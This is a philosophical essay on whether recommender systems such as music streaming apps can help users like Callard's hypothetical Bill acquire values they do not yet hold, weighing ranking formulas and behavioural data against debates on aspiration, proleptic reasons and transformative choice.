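# Aspiration and recommender systems: can software help people acquire values they do not yet hold?

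## What aspiration is, and what a recommender knows about its user

Aspiration is the work of coming to value something one does not yet fully value, such as chamber music, a craft or a field of scholarship. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) describes this work as struggling to keep up an interest that will only later become second nature, and repeatedly trying to get something right before knowing what getting it right would be. A recommender system (or recommender) is software that picks and orders the items a user sees on a service such as Spotify, YouTube or Instagram, usually by predicting how she will respond to them. Recommenders become relevant to aspiration whenever someone relies on one while trying to change her own taste.

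In one of Callard's invented examples, a man named Bill has never liked classical music but sets out to like it. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a year's subscription to the symphony. All this takes time and money he could have spent on other projects. If a friend asked why he bothers, Bill could answer that music is worthwhile in itself, but he would be repeating a phrase he does not yet understand.

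Suppose Bill also uses a streaming app. (His listening history and all the numbers for it below are illustrative.) He abandons string quartets after about three minutes and plays nearly every pop song to the end. He has told the app that he wants to love chamber music. The app therefore has records of what Bill does and what he says, but neither yet contains the value he is working toward.

### What Bill has and what he lacks

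Callard takes her account of valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On this account, someone who values a thing believes it is good, is emotionally sensitive to it, tends to see it as a source of reasons to act, and takes all of this to be warranted. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, illustrates these conditions with an operagoer who may feel ecstasy at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance. She finds these feelings appropriate, is not embarrassed by them, and gives opera some priority when deciding what to do.

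Believing that something is valuable is much less than valuing it. Callard believes that opera is valuable, as most people do, but her friends would be mystified if she travelled to Germany to hear it. The same trip would make sense for her mother, who values opera.

Bill has the belief, at least in outline, since he would hardly give up his evenings to music he thought worthless. He also has some of the motivation, because the music gives him a reason to buy tickets and attend a class. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard calls this kind of reason "proleptic", meaning that it draws on what appeals to Bill now and stands in for a value he cannot yet grasp. The main thing he lacks is the feeling. He is in an odd position when it comes to taking his responses to be warranted, because quartets bore him and he regards the boredom as a shortcoming in himself.

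Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's aspirants never seem to want to do the thing they are learning to value. Her music student respects music but takes no pleasure in it, so it is unclear why she ever began. Wolfson thinks that a real aspirant has already encountered some of the thing, likes it, and continues for that reason. This seems right about most people who take up an art. Callard does allow that the aspirant starts with a partial grasp of the value, so the disagreement is largely about how much that grasp explains. It matters to anyone building software for Bill, because a little early pleasure might show up in his listening history, for instance as one slow movement that he plays twice, while respect alone probably would not.

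### Three ways to change

People come to like new things all the time, but most of these changes are not aspiration. Callard uses two cases from her own life to distinguish between such changes.

When Callard, then a vegetarian, visited her extended family in Hungary, she kept refusing the meat dishes her relatives had cooked. She came to think that she was failing to be a good guest, so she started eating meat. She also tried to learn to like it, because she thought a good guest enjoys what her hosts offer. Callard calls this self-cultivation, which means changing one's habits, skills or desires to serve a value one already holds, in her case hospitality. Another example is joining a gym for the sake of one's health and hoping to come to enjoy exercise. The change may take months, but the person can see from the start what she stands to gain.

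The other case is her decision, in her early twenties, to enter a doctoral programme in classics at Berkeley. Asked what she hoped to get from it, she would have offered something vague about a fulfilling life. No value that she already held called for classics. She translated thousands of pages, composed Greek prose in the styles of Herodotus, Demosthenes and Plato, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. In the course of this work she began to see what was good about it, and to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts. This was aspiration. She was after the value of classics for its own sake, and she could not have said beforehand what that value was. (She later left for philosophy, so the work can succeed in part and still not settle a life.)

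People in the two kinds of case can behave identically. Callard stipulates that Bill does not expect music to relieve his stress at work, win him favour or make him look sophisticated. A second listener, with the same class, subscription and abandoned quartets, might want to hold his own at dinner with a music-loving boss. He is cultivating himself. He knows what he wants from the quartets and can tell when he has got it. A list of twenty famous pieces with a sentence about each might serve him very well, but it would do much less for Bill.

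People make both kinds of change themselves. In the third kind, passive change, a new habit or liking comes over someone, as when a woman loses her accent over years abroad or a man stops eating meat because the shops no longer stock it. Callard follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in using reasons to tell active change from passive change. A change is a person's own work if she makes it because she sees a reason to be in the new condition, and it happens to her if she can give no such reason. Callard writes that an aspirant does not end up with a new value as one might end up with "an ulcer or an inheritance". Parents, teachers and lovers may help the aspirant a great deal, but they assist her activity and do not replace it.

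Many cases are hard to classify. Kubala describes Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time and then lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. He gets caught up in the excitement, watches matches in pubs, learns about the German players and is upset when Germany loses the final, without ever judging football to be worth anything. Kubala uses the example to argue, against Scheffler, that a person can value something without believing it is valuable. It also illustrates a taste acquired without anyone working for it. Rafael chose to spend each evening in the pub, but not in order to become someone who cares about football. A recommender that kept putting quartets in front of a listener until he stopped skipping them might produce a similar change, which would be hard to call the listener's aspiration.

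### How a recommender picks the next song

Companies keep the details of their recommenders private, but the general design is well known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it in four stages, drawing on company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives the same four stages.

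The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove or flag items that break the platform's rules. Haydn's music breaks none, so this stage doesn't affect Bill. The second is candidate generation. A large platform may hold millions or billions of items, too many to examine closely for each user, so a quick and fairly crude method selects about 500 that might interest the user. This method is often a smaller version of the model that later scores the items. Candidate generation may matter more for Bill than any other stage. If the crude method finds little in his record to connect him with quartets, none will be among the 500, and the later stages can't recommend one.

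In the third stage, ranking, the system gives each candidate a score meant to capture the value of showing it to this user at this moment, then sorts the candidates by score. The last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalizes successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many similar videos can appear close together. Such a rule could stop Bill's list from being thirty near-identical pop songs. It would not necessarily bring him a quartet, because the slot would go to the highest-scoring dissimilar item, which might well be country or hip-hop.

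Most of the personalisation happens in the ranking score. Thorburn and colleagues call the formula behind it a value model, and Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes their simplified version:

Value = 1·Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected dwell time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" stands for a predicted probability, and dwell time is the time the user spends on the item. The first four terms predict engagement, or how the user might interact with the item, and the last three penalize poor quality. The weights are only examples, since real platforms set their own, sometimes separately for each user, and revise them when circumstances change. For instance, a bigger "like" button attracts more likes, so each like is then weaker evidence of what the user values. The formula also comes from social media, and a music service would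 presumably count saves and playlist additions instead of comments. The code X has published for its For You feed still computes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release of that code to January 2026.

The table applies the formula to two candidates for Bill, a movement of a string quartet and a pop song. The formula does not specify a unit for dwell time, so the table uses the fraction of the track that the system predicts Bill will play. The penalties are zero for both candidates.

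| Term | Weight | Quartet: prediction | Quartet: points | Pop song: prediction | Pop song: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Total | | | 1.15 | | 4.66 |

The pop song scores much higher than the quartet. If Bill made himself listen to every quartet to the end, until the system predicted he would finish this one, the quartet's score would rise to 4.15, still below the pop song's. The remaining points are for liking and sharing, which people mostly do with music they already enjoy.

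Suppose we measure dwell time in minutes instead, and the movement lasts twelve minutes and the song three. The expected dwell time is then 3 for the quartet and 2.85 for the song, and the totals become 12.15 and 12.26. Bill's taste hasn't changed, but two more seconds of expected listening would now rank the quartet first. What we can infer about a listener from such a score therefore depends heavily on choices that engineers made before he used the system.

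The score also concerns only the near future. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes most recommenders in use as "myopic", meaning that they predict the user's immediate response to the next set of items and rank on that basis. The formula has no term for what Bill might enjoy next year if he kept going. Spotify says it recommends only songs that a listener will very probably enjoy. This screens out the music that someone in Bill's position has set out to learn, though it is a sensible policy for most listeners on most evenings.

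### Where the predictions come from

The probabilities in the table come from models that engineers train on records of past behaviour. A behavioural signal is a record of something a user did, such as a click, a skip or the time she spent on an item. Spotify builds what it calls a taste profile from a listener's searching, listening, skipping and saving. These signals are attractive mainly because they are abundant. Stray and colleagues say platforms can get many orders of magnitude more data this way than by asking people questions.

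Besides a user's own record, most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's response to an item from the responses of users with similar histories. Brown describes this inference as actuarial, like an insurer's. If people with a certain property engaged with a kind of content, another person with that property probably will too. On social media, the most important property is past behaviour. Bill's past behaviour groups him with people who finish pop songs and abandon quartets, so the app will tend to predict that he will play what they went on to play, even though most of them were presumably not trying to become lovers of chamber music.

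Playing a whole song or skipping one may reveal less about a listener's taste than the "clear signals" Spotify staff have said it sends the company. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that the company added a button for discounting a playlist after listeners complained about their recommendations. They had been playing music to fall asleep or to entertain their children, or they shared an account, and they did not want that listening to count. Brown makes the general point with a user who stops on a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, hated it, or looked up because his spouse was talking to him. Bill's three minutes of Haydn are equally ambiguous. He may have given up on the piece, or he may have heard as much as he could take in for one night and mean to return to it tomorrow.

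The alternative is to ask him. Stated preferences are what users say they want, in a rating, a survey, a setting or a written request. A thumbs-up is a borderline case. Stray and colleagues group it with behavioural signals, even though users press it to tell the system something. Facebook has asked people whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube surveys viewers about videos it recommended earlier. Only a very small fraction of users are asked, so companies commonly train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Platforms also offer settings, but most people never change them. Still, a statement can convey information that a skip cannot, including second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as Bill's wish to want quartets.

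Bill is one of the few who would use the settings, and since 2026 he could make his request on Spotify. The company announced an editable taste profile at the South by Southwest festival that year (The Next Web, 14 March 2026). Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* says that what listeners write helps determine what the home page prioritises and what it plays down. According to the help page, *Taste Profile*, the feature is a test version for adult subscribers on mobile devices, affects only the home page, and cannot follow a fixed rule such as "always show".

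A company can fix those limits in a later version, but Bill's own difficulty would remain. A runner who asks for faster songs knows what she wants, and by the end of one run she can tell whether she got it. Bill can type that he wants to love chamber music, and the app can respond with more of it, but he cannot tell it whether to begin with Haydn or Bartók, or what he hopes to hear in either. He also cannot judge the results well, because that takes the ear he is trying to acquire. His clicks record his old taste, and his request names a taste he cannot yet describe. How could a recommender use the two to help him acquire it?

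## Callard's case that acquiring a value can be rational

Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons*, and at greater length in her book *Aspiration* (2018), that people in Bill's position have a reason to keep going, though an unusual one. Her main critics agree that such people can be rational, but see nothing unusual about their reasons. If Bill had no reason to keep going with quartets, a recommender that ignored his request would do him no harm and might spare him some boredom.

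### Why the effort looks irrational

A review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine describes the received picture of rational choice, in which every rational choice serves a desire the person already has. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard gives the example of going to the store for milk, where she knows what she is doing and why.

Bill's listening does not fit this picture. If he already valued classical music, he would not need a class to help him appreciate it, but if he doesn't value it, its value can hardly be his reason for listening. In Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018), Callard tells the economist Tyler Cowen that this reasoning seems to rule out trying to get into new things, because a person would need the interest before she could have a reason to acquire it. The puzzle resembles one about inquiry in Plato's *Meno*,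 according to which nobody can look for what she doesn't know, since she would not know how to start, and nobody needs to look for what she already knows.

Callard also states the problem as a dilemma, which she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Bill's new love of quartets follows rationally from values he already has, he has only worked out the consequences of being the person he was. If it has no rational connection with his earlier values, it is new, but it is hard to see how he could have brought it about himself. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, traces the problem to two assumptions. The first is that someone who acts to acquire a new value is not guided by her current ones, and the second is that conduct her current values do not guide is not fully her own. Anyone who accepts both must conclude that aspiration is impossible.

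Bill cannot come to value quartets simply by deciding to. He might review everything he cares about and conclude that someone with his values ought to care about chamber music too. Callard points out that this would change only his judgement about what he ought to value, so the slow movement would still bore him.

### The reasons that fall short

Callard argues that even if Bill already likes music a little, this liking doesn't explain his effort to like it more. A desire by itself explains only why someone tries to satisfy it, not why she tries to strengthen it. If Bill enjoys about ten minutes of Haydn a month, his enjoyment gives him a reason to play ten minutes a month, but no reason to become someone who wants two hours. Wolfson quotes a passage in which Callard compares two listeners, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with that and Anne isn't, so only Anne has a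 reason to take a music appreciation class. Her liking for music can't be that reason, because Sue likes it just as much.

Anne may also have a second-order desire, a desire to want music more. Callard accepts this but thinks that this desire needs a reason too. If someone asks Anne why she has it, she will have to mention the value of music, which she is badly placed to appreciate.

An ordinary reward, such as a good grade, is no better as an explanation. Callard imagines two students in the same music class, whom the philosopher Paul Katsafanas (2019) names Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad wants only the grade and would happily get it without learning what is good about music, for example by using a leaked answer sheet. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would turn down any way of getting it that did not also help her to appreciate music. She is not yet a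 music lover, though, and keeps herself listening by promising herself chocolate or daydreaming about walking into a concert hall as someone who appreciates music. Explaining her listening by the grade alone would miss the difference between her and Brad.

Jane might say instead that she wants to be more cultured, or to lead a fuller life. She may well want these things, but pottery or Russian novels would serve them too, so they don't explain why she persists with symphonies. Callard tells Marshall that a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" is not an aspirant unless she is trying to find something more specific. Jane also differs from someone who wants a pleasant evening but hasn't decided how to spend it. That person can judge for herself whether dinner with friends was pleasant, but Jane can't yet tell whether she is listening well, and on Callard's view she has to rely on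 other people to assess her.

Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, discusses pretending as a further substitute. A woman who wants to like yoga may act as if her class relaxes her while she feels confused and uncomfortable, and in time the act may become real. Callard allows that aspirants do some pretending but insists that pretending is different from trying. Thomason agrees but asks how anyone could tell which is going on. The beginner may not know whether she is starting to relax or just telling herself so, and her friends may suspect that she only likes the idea of being a yoga person. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't count against the distinction itself, just as lying differs from being mistaken even though we often can't tell from outside which someone is doing.

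### A reason with two faces

Callard concludes that Jane acts on a different kind of reason, a proleptic reason, which has two "faces". The proximate face is what appeals to Jane now, such as the grade and the chocolate. On Conversations with Tyler, Callard adds slightly more embarrassing examples, such as admiring people in the class or fantasizing about a life enriched by classical music. The distal face is the value of music itself, as it will one day move the person Jane is trying to become. If Jane cites that value now, her words will be "a little bit hollow", and she won't be able to say much more if pressed.

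Callard holds that the value of music and the good grade combine into a single reason for Jane, which is double "because she herself is in transition". Callard rejects the simpler view that Jane has two separate reasons, as a person may walk to the store both for milk and for the exercise. Someone who was fully moved by the value of music, and who also wanted a good grade, would be a music lover who had strangely enrolled in a beginners' class. The grade on its own would make Jane another Brad, and music does not yet move her enough to be a complete reason on its own.

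The chocolate shows how the combination is supposed to work. It gets Jane through the last ten minutes of a symphony, which the value of music cannot yet do. But she would not accept just any bribe. If her flatmate offered her chocolate for leaving the symphony on while Jane answered her messages, she would see that the offer defeats the purpose, even though she would get the chocolate and the music would play to the end. She uses her thin idea of what music might be worth to decide which inducements to accept, and she hopes to stop needing them. Callard tells Marshall that the aspirant is embarrassed that grades and appearances matter to her, and that a proleptic reason is "an acknowledgedly defective variant" of a standard one.

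Callard explains what makes Jane's conduct rational, rather than merely hopeful, by reversing the usual order of authority between a person's earlier and later selves. In aspiration, the later self sets a standard that the present self tries to understand and approach, whereas in self-cultivation the present self sets a standard for the later self to meet. Callard holds that Jane's present desires and ideas, not anything in the future, cause her to go to class. But whether those desires and ideas are any good depends on how well they match the outlook of someone who values music.

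Callard adds that an aspirant's effort becomes open to criticism as it goes on. Early on, it is more like a wish, and nobody tells a person that her wish is irrational. Later, someone who knows her can appropriately say "Try harder, you can do this", or tell her that it isn't working and she should stop.

### Williams and the limits of present motives

If Callard is right, then internalism, a well-known theory of reasons, is wrong. Bernard Williams set out the theory in "Internal and External Reasons". Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, explains that for Williams, a person's reasons depend on their psychological makeup, specifically on what he calls their "subjective motivational set". *Proleptic Reasons* describes internalism as the view that what I have reason to do is whatever I could arrive at by rational extrapolation from my current desires.

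The extrapolation can be quite long. If Bill wants to please his sister, and she is playing the viola on Friday, he has a reason to go and hear her even if he has forgotten the date. A friend may tell a man who is indifferent to music, and to everything it could bring him, that he has a reason to go to concerts anyway because music is wonderful. On Williams's view the friend is wrong. It might be good if the man went, but none of his existing motivations could give him a reason to go. Much of the view's appeal comes from cases like this one, where telling someone he has a reason seems little more than nagging.

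An internalist can explain the proximate face of Jane's reason, because she wants the grade. Callard thinks the distal face is a problem for internalism, because Jane would have to reach the intrinsic value of music by deliberating from what moves her now. Callard argues that she can't do this even if deliberation includes a good deal of imagination, because the imagination she would need comes with the ear for music she is trying to acquire. If she does come to value music for its own sake, she will have learned something, and *Proleptic Reasons* argues that learning a new way of valuing is not a way of satisfying values one already has. So either Jane has no reason to pursue music for its own sake or, as Callard concludes, some reasons are not internal.

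Wolfson defends internalism by going back to Anne and Sue. The two women like music equally, but Anne is dissatisfied with how much she likes it. She feels this dissatisfaction now, so it is plainly part of her motivational set, and an internalist can use it to explain why Anne should take the class and Sue needn't. Callard answers, in the interview with Marshall, that such dissatisfaction "is not just another desire" but an attempt to acquire one. She compares it to an arrow in flight. Even a complete list of the arrow's positions seems to leave out that it is moving, and she thinks a list of what Anne wants at each moment similarly leaves out that Anne is moving toward a new desire.

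The comparison explains Callard's position better than it supports it, since many people think that moving just is being in different places at different times. We can also describe Anne in a more ordinary way, by comparing her to a woman who receives an anonymous letter and badly wants to know who wrote it. The woman's desire is entirely present, although she can't say whom it concerns. Callard could reply (this is a reconstruction) that the woman knows what an answer would look like and will recognise it when she gets one, while Anne does not know what she would be getting if the class succeeded. That difference is real but probably not enough to refute Williams, because he requires a route from Anne's present motives to the class, and her dissatisfaction provides one. Callard does establish that we can learn rather little from Anne's present motives about what she would count as success.

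### Katsafanas on learning to love running

Katsafanas thinks that Callard has created her own puzzle by looking for a single desire behind months or years of activity. He describes how he learned to love running. At first he detested it and wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked being outside, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge, and he deliberately tried to make himself enjoy running. After a while it became easier, so the unpleasantness stopped counting against it. He also began to appreciate things he had not noticed before, such as the sense of control over his own fatigue. Early on he had sufficient but not overwhelming reason to run, and later he had overwhelming reason. At every point he ran for the reasons he had then, and those reasons changed over time.

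He also asks why two considerations that do not simply add up should make a special kind of reason. Skilled athletes want to face real opposition and also to win. If they wanted only difficulty, they could put rocks in their socks, and if they wanted only victory, they could play against children. The two wishes shape each other, so they look for opponents who are strong but beatable, and nobody thinks we need a new theory of reasons to understand this.

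Nor does Katsafanas think that Jane's vagueness about her goal sets her apart. People who quarrel with a friend know that they are arguing about who was at fault, and may have little idea of the jealousy or old resentment that drives them. They are still acting intentionally. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, on whose account an agent needs only a rudimentary idea of what she is doing and why. Jane has that much. She can say that music seems valuable to her, that she can't yet explain its value and would like to, and that people she respects love it. (Katsafanas notes in passing that Callard's aspirants always have such people to look to. None of them aspires to value something that nobody else values.)

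Katsafanas published the review in a 2021 symposium on Callard's book, and a University of Chicago (2025) list of her publications includes a "Response to Critics" from the same symposium. The next three answers are reconstructions that apply what Callard says in her book and interviews to Katsafanas's examples.

Callard could say that Katsafanas's running example describes something other than aspiration. He already valued fresh air, a clear head and a challenge, and running served all three. Wanting to enjoy running for the sake of those values would be self-cultivation. The later pleasures, such as control over his fatigue, came along the way, and he doesn't say he was looking for them. So the example explains how someone can come to love a thing for itself without proleptic reasons, but it leaves open whether Jane is doing the same, since she seeks the value of music from the start.

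The example of the athlete is easier to answer. He knows what a hard match and winning are like, and he already values both. Jane's reason includes a part whose worth she can't yet appreciate. Callard was mistaken to rely so heavily on the point that Jane's reasons don't add up, because the athlete's don't either, but she can drop that point and still distinguish the two cases.

As for vagueness, Callard could grant that people rarely understand their goals completely, but reply that Jane recognizes this as a problem and is trying to solve it. She goes to class to understand her goal better, whereas a man in a quarrel is not usually trying to find out what the quarrel is about.

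Katsafanas has a good response to this last point, since wanting to understand something better is itself an ordinary desire, and one he has already attributed to Jane. He and Callard now agree about nearly everything in her mind. Both say that she has some present attractions, a thin idea that music is worth the effort, and a wish to do better. They disagree about whether that thin idea is one more item in the bundle or the standard by which she judges the rest. Jane's refusal of the answer sheet and the flatmate's chocolate favours Callard, because it suggests that she uses the idea to sort her other reasons. But a person can use an ordinary goal in the same way, as when someone saving for a house turns down a holiday. Katsafanas seems right that we do not need a new kind of reason to explain why Jane goes to class, though his bundle explains less about what she would accept as success.

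### Wolfson on what the student already likes

Wolfson asks instead whether anyone like Jane exists. He objects that Callard's aspirants don't seem to want the thing they pursue, so he redescribes the music student in two ways.

In the version he finds believable, some experience has already caught the student's interest. Perhaps she felt baffled, put off and intrigued at once by a piece of music, as Wolfson remembers feeling when he was introduced to free improvisation, or she read a critic who had evidently heard more in a performance than she had. If someone asks why she is taking the class, she can say that music interests her, that a certain piece made her curious, or that other people are getting something from music that she is missing. These are complete and satisfactory answers for a learner. When her enthusiasm flags, she reminds herself why she came or decides that music isn't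 for her after all. Chocolate may help on a bad night, but it could not keep her going if she had forgotten why she was taking the class.

Wolfson's other description is less kind, and he thinks it fits what Callard actually writes. This student feels guilty about not enjoying music and goes to class to repair a defect in herself. She doesn't care whether the subject is music or stamp collecting. Such people exist, and Wolfson admits he was one, though at least some of the time he ended up realising that he didn't care about any of it. The strong dissatisfaction they feel with themselves now is a clear, if unflattering, reason for their efforts.

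So Wolfson doesn't need the distal face on either description. He thinks Callard gets it by shifting what she means by the aspirant's partial grasp of the value. She presents it as something the aspirant has now, but when she explains how the aspirant's reason works, she treats it as a placeholder for a complete grasp that will come later. Wolfson prefers an older account, taken from Plato, Aristotle and the classicist Myles Burnyeat, on which we learn that skiing is enjoyable by skiing and coming to enjoy it, and the enjoyment and the understanding grow together. When Callard claims that Jane's desire is too weak to explain her effort, he can therefore reply that the desire will no longer be weak by the time anyone could reasonably tell her to try harder.

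In the interview with Marshall, Callard gives desire a role. She says a person can acquire a new desire only if she already has an old one that points her roughly in the right direction. The new desire may turn out to be the fullest expression of the old one. Her example is Alcibiades, the ambitious young Athenian in Plato's dialogues, who would rather die than rule over anything less than the whole world. Socrates tries to show him that he really wants wisdom. Political office is the proximate face of his desire, and wisdom is the distal face. Wolfson also discusses Alcibiades, but describes him as ashamed of his life whenever he is with Socrates and yet without any wish to do philosophy. When Socrates invites him to think things through together, Alcibiades is mainly annoyed that they didn't sleep together.

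This disagreement about Alcibiades matters because it concerns which desires can begin the process of acquiring a value. Wolfson requires some desire for the thing itself from the start, such as pleasure in the music itself. Callard allows the process to begin with a desire for something else, like power or classmates' approval, provided the person is moving toward something better. Both kinds of beginning seem to occur. Many people first sat through a symphony because they wanted to impress somebody, and some of them came to enjoy the music.

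Callard might also reply (again a reconstruction) that a partial grasp does more to explain how the student starts than which direction she then takes. If she loved one lush slow movement, her pleasure gives her a reason to find more of them, and film soundtracks are full of them. It gives her little reason to persist with a Bartók quartet in which she can find nothing similar. Wolfson would point to her belief that other listeners hear something there that she doesn't, and to her curiosity about it. That is fair, but believing that others hear something is not the same as having a taste of it herself, so when the music is hardest for her, Wolfson's student begins to look more like Callard's.

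On the whole, Wolfson gives the more convincing picture of how people usually become interested in things. Callard is better on what happens when that interest fails and they continue anyway. She says, for instance, that a would-be music lover must spend part of her attention on checking whether she is paying attention. Wolfson says this rings completely false to him, but people who have wondered during their first opera whether they were enjoying it may disagree.

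### What each account implies for a recommender

If Wolfson is right, software could look for a real aspirant's early liking. Bill might search for a quartet he heard in a film, or return to a piece he had abandoned. A system that averaged over his whole history would probably miss these signs among hundreds of pop songs, but an engineer could try to detect them. If Bill showed none after a year of trying, that would be some evidence that he was interested in improving himself and not in quartets, and Wolfson would see nothing wrong with his giving up.

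Katsafanas's view is also fairly encouraging to engineers. Bill's reasons are ordinary at any moment, but they change, so a system that relied on last year's history would be wrong about him this year. Many of his reasons would also come from outside the app. He may listen to Haydn on Wednesday because he has promised to discuss it with a friend on Thursday. Similarly, Katsafanas's early reasons for running had little to do with running, and someone who saw only his times and distances would not have guessed them.

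On Callard's account, better data would not fully solve the problem. Even if an app could predict to the second when Bill will abandon each quartet, it would be measuring how much quartets attract him now, which understates what he is after. What does get him to listen may have little to do with music, and a system that learned to supply it could go badly wrong. If Bill finishes quartets when he earns a badge for doing so, for example, the system might learn to recommend whatever earns badges fastest. Brad would be delighted with this. Jane might use the badges for a while, as she uses chocolate, but she would want a system that helped her stop needing them.

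Brad and Jane could easily have the same record of plays in the week before the exam. What Jane says about her aim would help distinguish her from Brad, even though she can't explain it well. But it would not be conclusive, because people also say such things when they like the thought of being cultured, as Thomason's yoga student may like the thought of being healthy. Thomason also doubts that most changes in what people value are as deliberate as Callard's examples. She imagines starting to exercise early because no other hour is free, and later discovering that she has become a morning person and can say what is good about it. A recommender that treated every such change as aspiration would be wrong about many users.

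On Callard's view, an engineer has no complete target for the users who do aspire. The listener Bill hopes to become could say which recommendations were good, but nobody can ask that listener yet, and he may never exist.

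## The problem of choosing for a self with different values

Bill as he is now and the music lover he hopes to become would judge the same evening of Haydn very differently, and the standard theory of rational choice has trouble with such cases. On that theory, a rational person takes the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much she values an outcome:

Expected utility of an act = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

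Suppose Bill is deciding whether to see his favourite pop band at an outdoor concert. (All the numbers about Bill in this section are illustrative.) A dry concert would be worth 10 to him, a wet one 2 and an evening at home 5. If the chance of rain is one in four, going has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so he should go. Rain would not change how much he values any of these outcomes.

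Listening to chamber music for years is different, because Bill does it to change what he values. If it works, he will value quartets highly, but if he never starts, he will go on valuing them very little. The formula needs one utility for a life with quartets, and Bill could assign a high one based on the values he would acquire or a low one based on the values he has now.

Philosophers call a choice transformative if its outcome will change what the chooser values or reveal something she could not have known beforehand. The usual example is becoming a parent. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* adds emigration, citing research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi that suggests migrants' values shift towards those of the society they join.

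### Decisions that straddle two personalities

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. An essay from Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates her small decisions with a shopper who faces a shelf of identical boxes of corn flakes and just picks one, because deliberating would make no sense. In medium-sized decisions, people compare their options in the ordinary way. Ullmann-Margalit thought that this kind of comparison doesn't work for the biggest ones either.

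Ullmann-Margalit called one kind of big decision "opting". *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) lists its four marks: it transforms the person, it is irreversible, the person makes it in full awareness, and the rejected option continues to haunt them. Ullmann-Margalit's example is a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He now approved of preferences he had disapproved of before the birth. If we want to know whether he chose well, Ullmann-Margalit asks, "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

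Ullmann-Margalit held that such a choice involves two personalities, each with its own basis for judging what is rational. The person choosing is mainly ignorant about the future self who will assess the result, rather than about the world. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) reports her conclusion that all the person can do is make a leap of faith.

Ullmann-Margalit also argued more generally that all reasoning starts from basic values, as a proof starts from axioms, and that nobody can justify the axioms from within the system. A change in someone's basic values would therefore have to happen without reasons. Ben-Menahem replies that people's values are nothing like a deductive system. We can't list them all, and we often find that a commitment we took to be fundamental is shallow. She thinks people revise their values more as scientists revise theories, by noticing unwanted consequences.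 This fits Bill fairly well, since he can try quartets for a year and see how it goes. But he would still have to interpret the result. If he is bored, quartets may not be for him, or he may not have learned how to listen to them yet.

Bill also differs from the reluctant father in that he can cancel his subscription and already wants the preferences he would acquire. So he isn't opting in Ullmann-Margalit's full sense, and his problem is milder. He still faces it, though, because by his present tastes, the evenings he gives to quartets would be better spent on something else.

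### Paul on experiences nobody can evaluate beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul described a second difficulty in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Tasting Vegemite is a standard example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences. Paul thinks becoming a parent is both.

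Villiger (2024) sets out her argument in *Transformative Experience*. To calculate an option's expected utility, a person needs a value for each outcome. Part of that value depends on what the outcome would be like to live through, which they find out by imagining it. If they have never had an experience of that kind, they can't imagine it, so they don't know that part of the value. Knowing the rest doesn't help, because the missing part could be good or bad enough to outweigh it.

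Chang doubts that many experiences are this inaccessible. A first-time parent has already loved people, lost sleep and perhaps looked after a pet, and can ask other parents. Chang thinks that even a deaf person could put a rough value on hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony by considering the different ways people respond to it and asking friends in a similar position. She also discusses Mike May, who partly regained his sight through an operation after 43 years of blindness. May could have estimated a 50% chance that seeing would be thrilling, a 35% chance that it would be confusing and depressing, and so on, because he had been thrilled, confused and depressed before.

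Some of Chang's values are too rough to be of much use. She says we can know that having a child is better than being skinned alive, but a prospective parent needs to compare it with not having a child, and Bill needs to compare quartets with songs he enjoys. Her use of probabilities is more promising. Bill knows what it is like to be bored by music and to be moved by it, so he can at least estimate how likely each is. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against Paul's view that transformative cases are special, though people could still predict both poorly.

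Paul's own solution is to change what the choice is about. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul argues that a person who rationally chooses to become a parent does so to discover who she will become, not because she knows what parenthood will be like or because experts say it will make her happier. Someone who declines with the same understanding chooses to keep her current self. Villiger calls the value of such a discovery revelatory value, and it doesn't depend on whether the new life turns out to be good.

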